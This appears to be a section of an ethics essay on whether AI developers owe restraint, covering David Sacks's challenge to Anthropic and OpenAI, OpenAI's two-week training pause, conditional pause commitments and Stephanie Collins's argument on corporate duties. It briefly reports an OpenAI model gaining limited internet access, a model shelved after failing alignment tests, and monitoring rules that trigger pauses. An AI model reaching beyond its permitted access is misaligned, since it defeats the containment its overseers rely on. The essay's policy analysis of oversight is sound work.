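
### Restraint without an agreement

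David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI in September to go ahead and slow down. He said that if the two companies did not want superintelligence, they could simply "agree not to build it" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told them to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop seeking an approval process that would replace product liability. The next day he told Bloomberg that making a product safe was a basic duty and that the companies seemed to be bargaining over it, according to a Chinese report of the interview (凤凰网, 2026, *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头*).

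Sacks is right that nobody earns a favour by refraining from endangering other people. If a company owes some restraint regardless of what its rivals do, it owes that restraint even before it gets a waiver. But when he advises the two companies simply to "agree", he overlooks that an agreement between competitors is what creates the antitrust problem. Product liability is also a weak deterrent against a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it has and dead victims can't sue.

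Sacks does not share the companies' fears either. He opposes a slowdown of the whole industry, though he would accept standards for independent audits. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that "this is becoming a panic". It is fair to test whether the companies mean what they say, and his challenge is best taken as such a test.

In August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that a significant number of other jobs stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

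OpenAI also introduced a rule for future runs, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Monitoring tools have 30 minutes to raise an alert after they detect something worrying, and staff have to pause the run if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Professor Procrastinate needs a rule like this, because staff no longer have to find the resolve to stop on the day. The precautions require 20% more computing power during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

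The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Reuters reported in October that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release that month, because the model fell short in alignment tests. In between, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error.

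These decisions show that a leading company can pause and remain a leading company. They are weaker evidence about slowing the field for everyone's sake, because OpenAI stopped after its own containment failed, which would have required it to stop even if it had no competitors.

There is little sign that OpenAI's restraint slowed anyone else. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded to the August pause by saying its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, and notes that neither company was stopping. The pause may have made talks easier. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reports that by 11 September Altman had talked at a staff meeting about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. But two weeks is too short to tell whether rivals would follow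 a company that slowed down or overtake it.

Anthropic's position on pausing alone has changed more than OpenAI's. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it promised to pause training whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards, except in an extreme emergency. In October 2024 it added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because it would then add little to the risk. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause even if its rivals did not, but kept a narrower commitment to delay development if it was in the lead and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

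Anthropic thus moved from promising to slow down whatever others did to slowing only as far as its lead over competitors allows. The change may be more honest, if the company would never have kept the original promise. One would also expect it from a company whose promise was becoming expensive. The only step in Amodei's September plan that Anthropic took unconditionally was admitting evaluators, which does not limit how fast it develops AI.

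### Promises to slow if the others do

If two developers each promise to slow down if the other does, both can race forever without breaking their word, because each is waiting for the other. A useful conditional commitment therefore needs a way to start. For example, a developer could promise to cut capabilities research to a fifth of its computing power on 1 March if three named rivals have made the same promise by then. No developer has to slow down first, and on 2 March everyone can see who kept their word. Because of antitrust law, the companies might need to put such terms into a proposed law instead of a private pact.

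The condition a company sets for slowing down shows a good deal about how sincere it is. If it will slow only when every developer in the world does, any one of them can release it from its promise by refusing. A sincere company will look for a condition its rivals could realistically meet, or offer to slow a little when some rivals do and more when others join. It will also prepare, for instance by keeping its contracts flexible, since Aas's duty to be ready requires it to be able to act when the others do.

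This gives outsiders a way to apply Goodin's test, though it does not prove what a company would do. A company has a good claim to be willing if it has stated a reachable condition for pausing, prepared to act on it and done nothing to keep that condition from being met. A chief executive's remark to an interviewer that a pause would be good is not enough on its own.

A company can also reserve the right to relax its safeguards if a rival does. In April 2025, OpenAI said that it might "adjust" its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). It added that it would still keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's 2024 clause was similar. Unlike a promise to slow if others slow, which rewards a rival's restraint, a warning of this kind does little to deter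 a reckless rival. Weaker safeguards would mostly harm the public, which has done nothing to deserve it.

Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, reports a better kind of commitment. Altman said that OpenAI now writes a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the work is safe enough, before any training run it expects to "significantly increase capability". OpenAI can do this whatever its rivals do. If the evidence is inadequate, the company has a reason not to start the run, even if its rivals go ahead with theirs.

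### How much a company has to give up

A developer might accept all this and still object that slowing down while others do not would ruin it. Many philosophers think morality cannot ask a person to give up everything that matters to her, even to save others. Stephanie Collins argues in *How Much Can We Ask of Collective Agents?* that this limit does not protect companies and states. She considers three reasons for protecting people's deepest projects and finds that none extends to groups.

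One reason people may pursue their own projects is reciprocity. If I ought to help you get in touch with a long-lost friend, you must be permitted to pursue that friendship, and so I must be permitted to pursue my own friendships. But few people think that anyone has a duty to help a company become the market leader. Another reason is that people's projects give their lives meaning from their own point of view. A company also pursues goals, but Collins thinks it has less authority over them than a person has over theirs, because its founders gave it the procedure it uses to choose them.

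The remaining reason is fairness, which is closest to what developers complain about. The philosopher Liam Murphy argues that willing people shouldn't have to do more just because others refuse to do their share. Collins replies that we don't owe companies fairness in the way we owe it to people. Even if we ought to treat oil companies equally, that would be a reason to demand that they all change rather than to excuse the ones that complain. The same reply works against an AI company that calls it unfair to slow down while its rivals race.

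On this view, only two things limit what a company owes. The first is what it can do, given how it makes decisions and the purposes it cannot abandon. Friends who have formed a basketball team cannot become a knitting circle overnight, though they could in time. ExxonMobil's ventures into biofuels, wind and solar power suggest that its lasting purpose is to supply energy, and that it could therefore stop selling oil. An AI company that sells access to existing models likewise has a business other than training stronger ones. If it needs months to reorganise around that business, it ought to start now.

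The second limit is harm to other people. An engineer who loses her job has a complaint, as does a pensioner whose savings were in the company's shares. Collins counts even the company's own members as outsiders here, because they suffer in their private lives rather than as parts of the company. A developer that says "we would lose billions" therefore has to explain who would be worse off and by how much, and compare their losses with the danger to everyone else.

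This is stricter than the parity that Collins and Lawford-Smith defended, on which groups' duties weigh about as much as individuals' do. It may be too strict, because if careful people knew that their companies would have to accept ruin whenever rivals behaved badly, fewer might found companies, leaving the field to people who ignore such duties. Collins allows this objection, since it concerns harm to the public rather than what the company deserves.

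Her argument removes an excuse but doesn't establish that a company must slow down alone. If slowing alone would put a more dangerous developer in charge, the people endangered by that developer would have a strong complaint against the company's decision to slow down. The replacement argument can therefore still justify some racing, but lost profit cannot. A company that makes the replacement argument should be able to show that it isn't merely protecting its profit.

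The same goes for governments. Neither the United States, which is ahead, nor China, which is second, can justify refusing to slow its companies by its wish to be first. Either government can appeal to the safety of its own citizens, but it must then explain why a faster race would make them safer, and how many months any lead it had would have let it slow down before doing so put them at risk.
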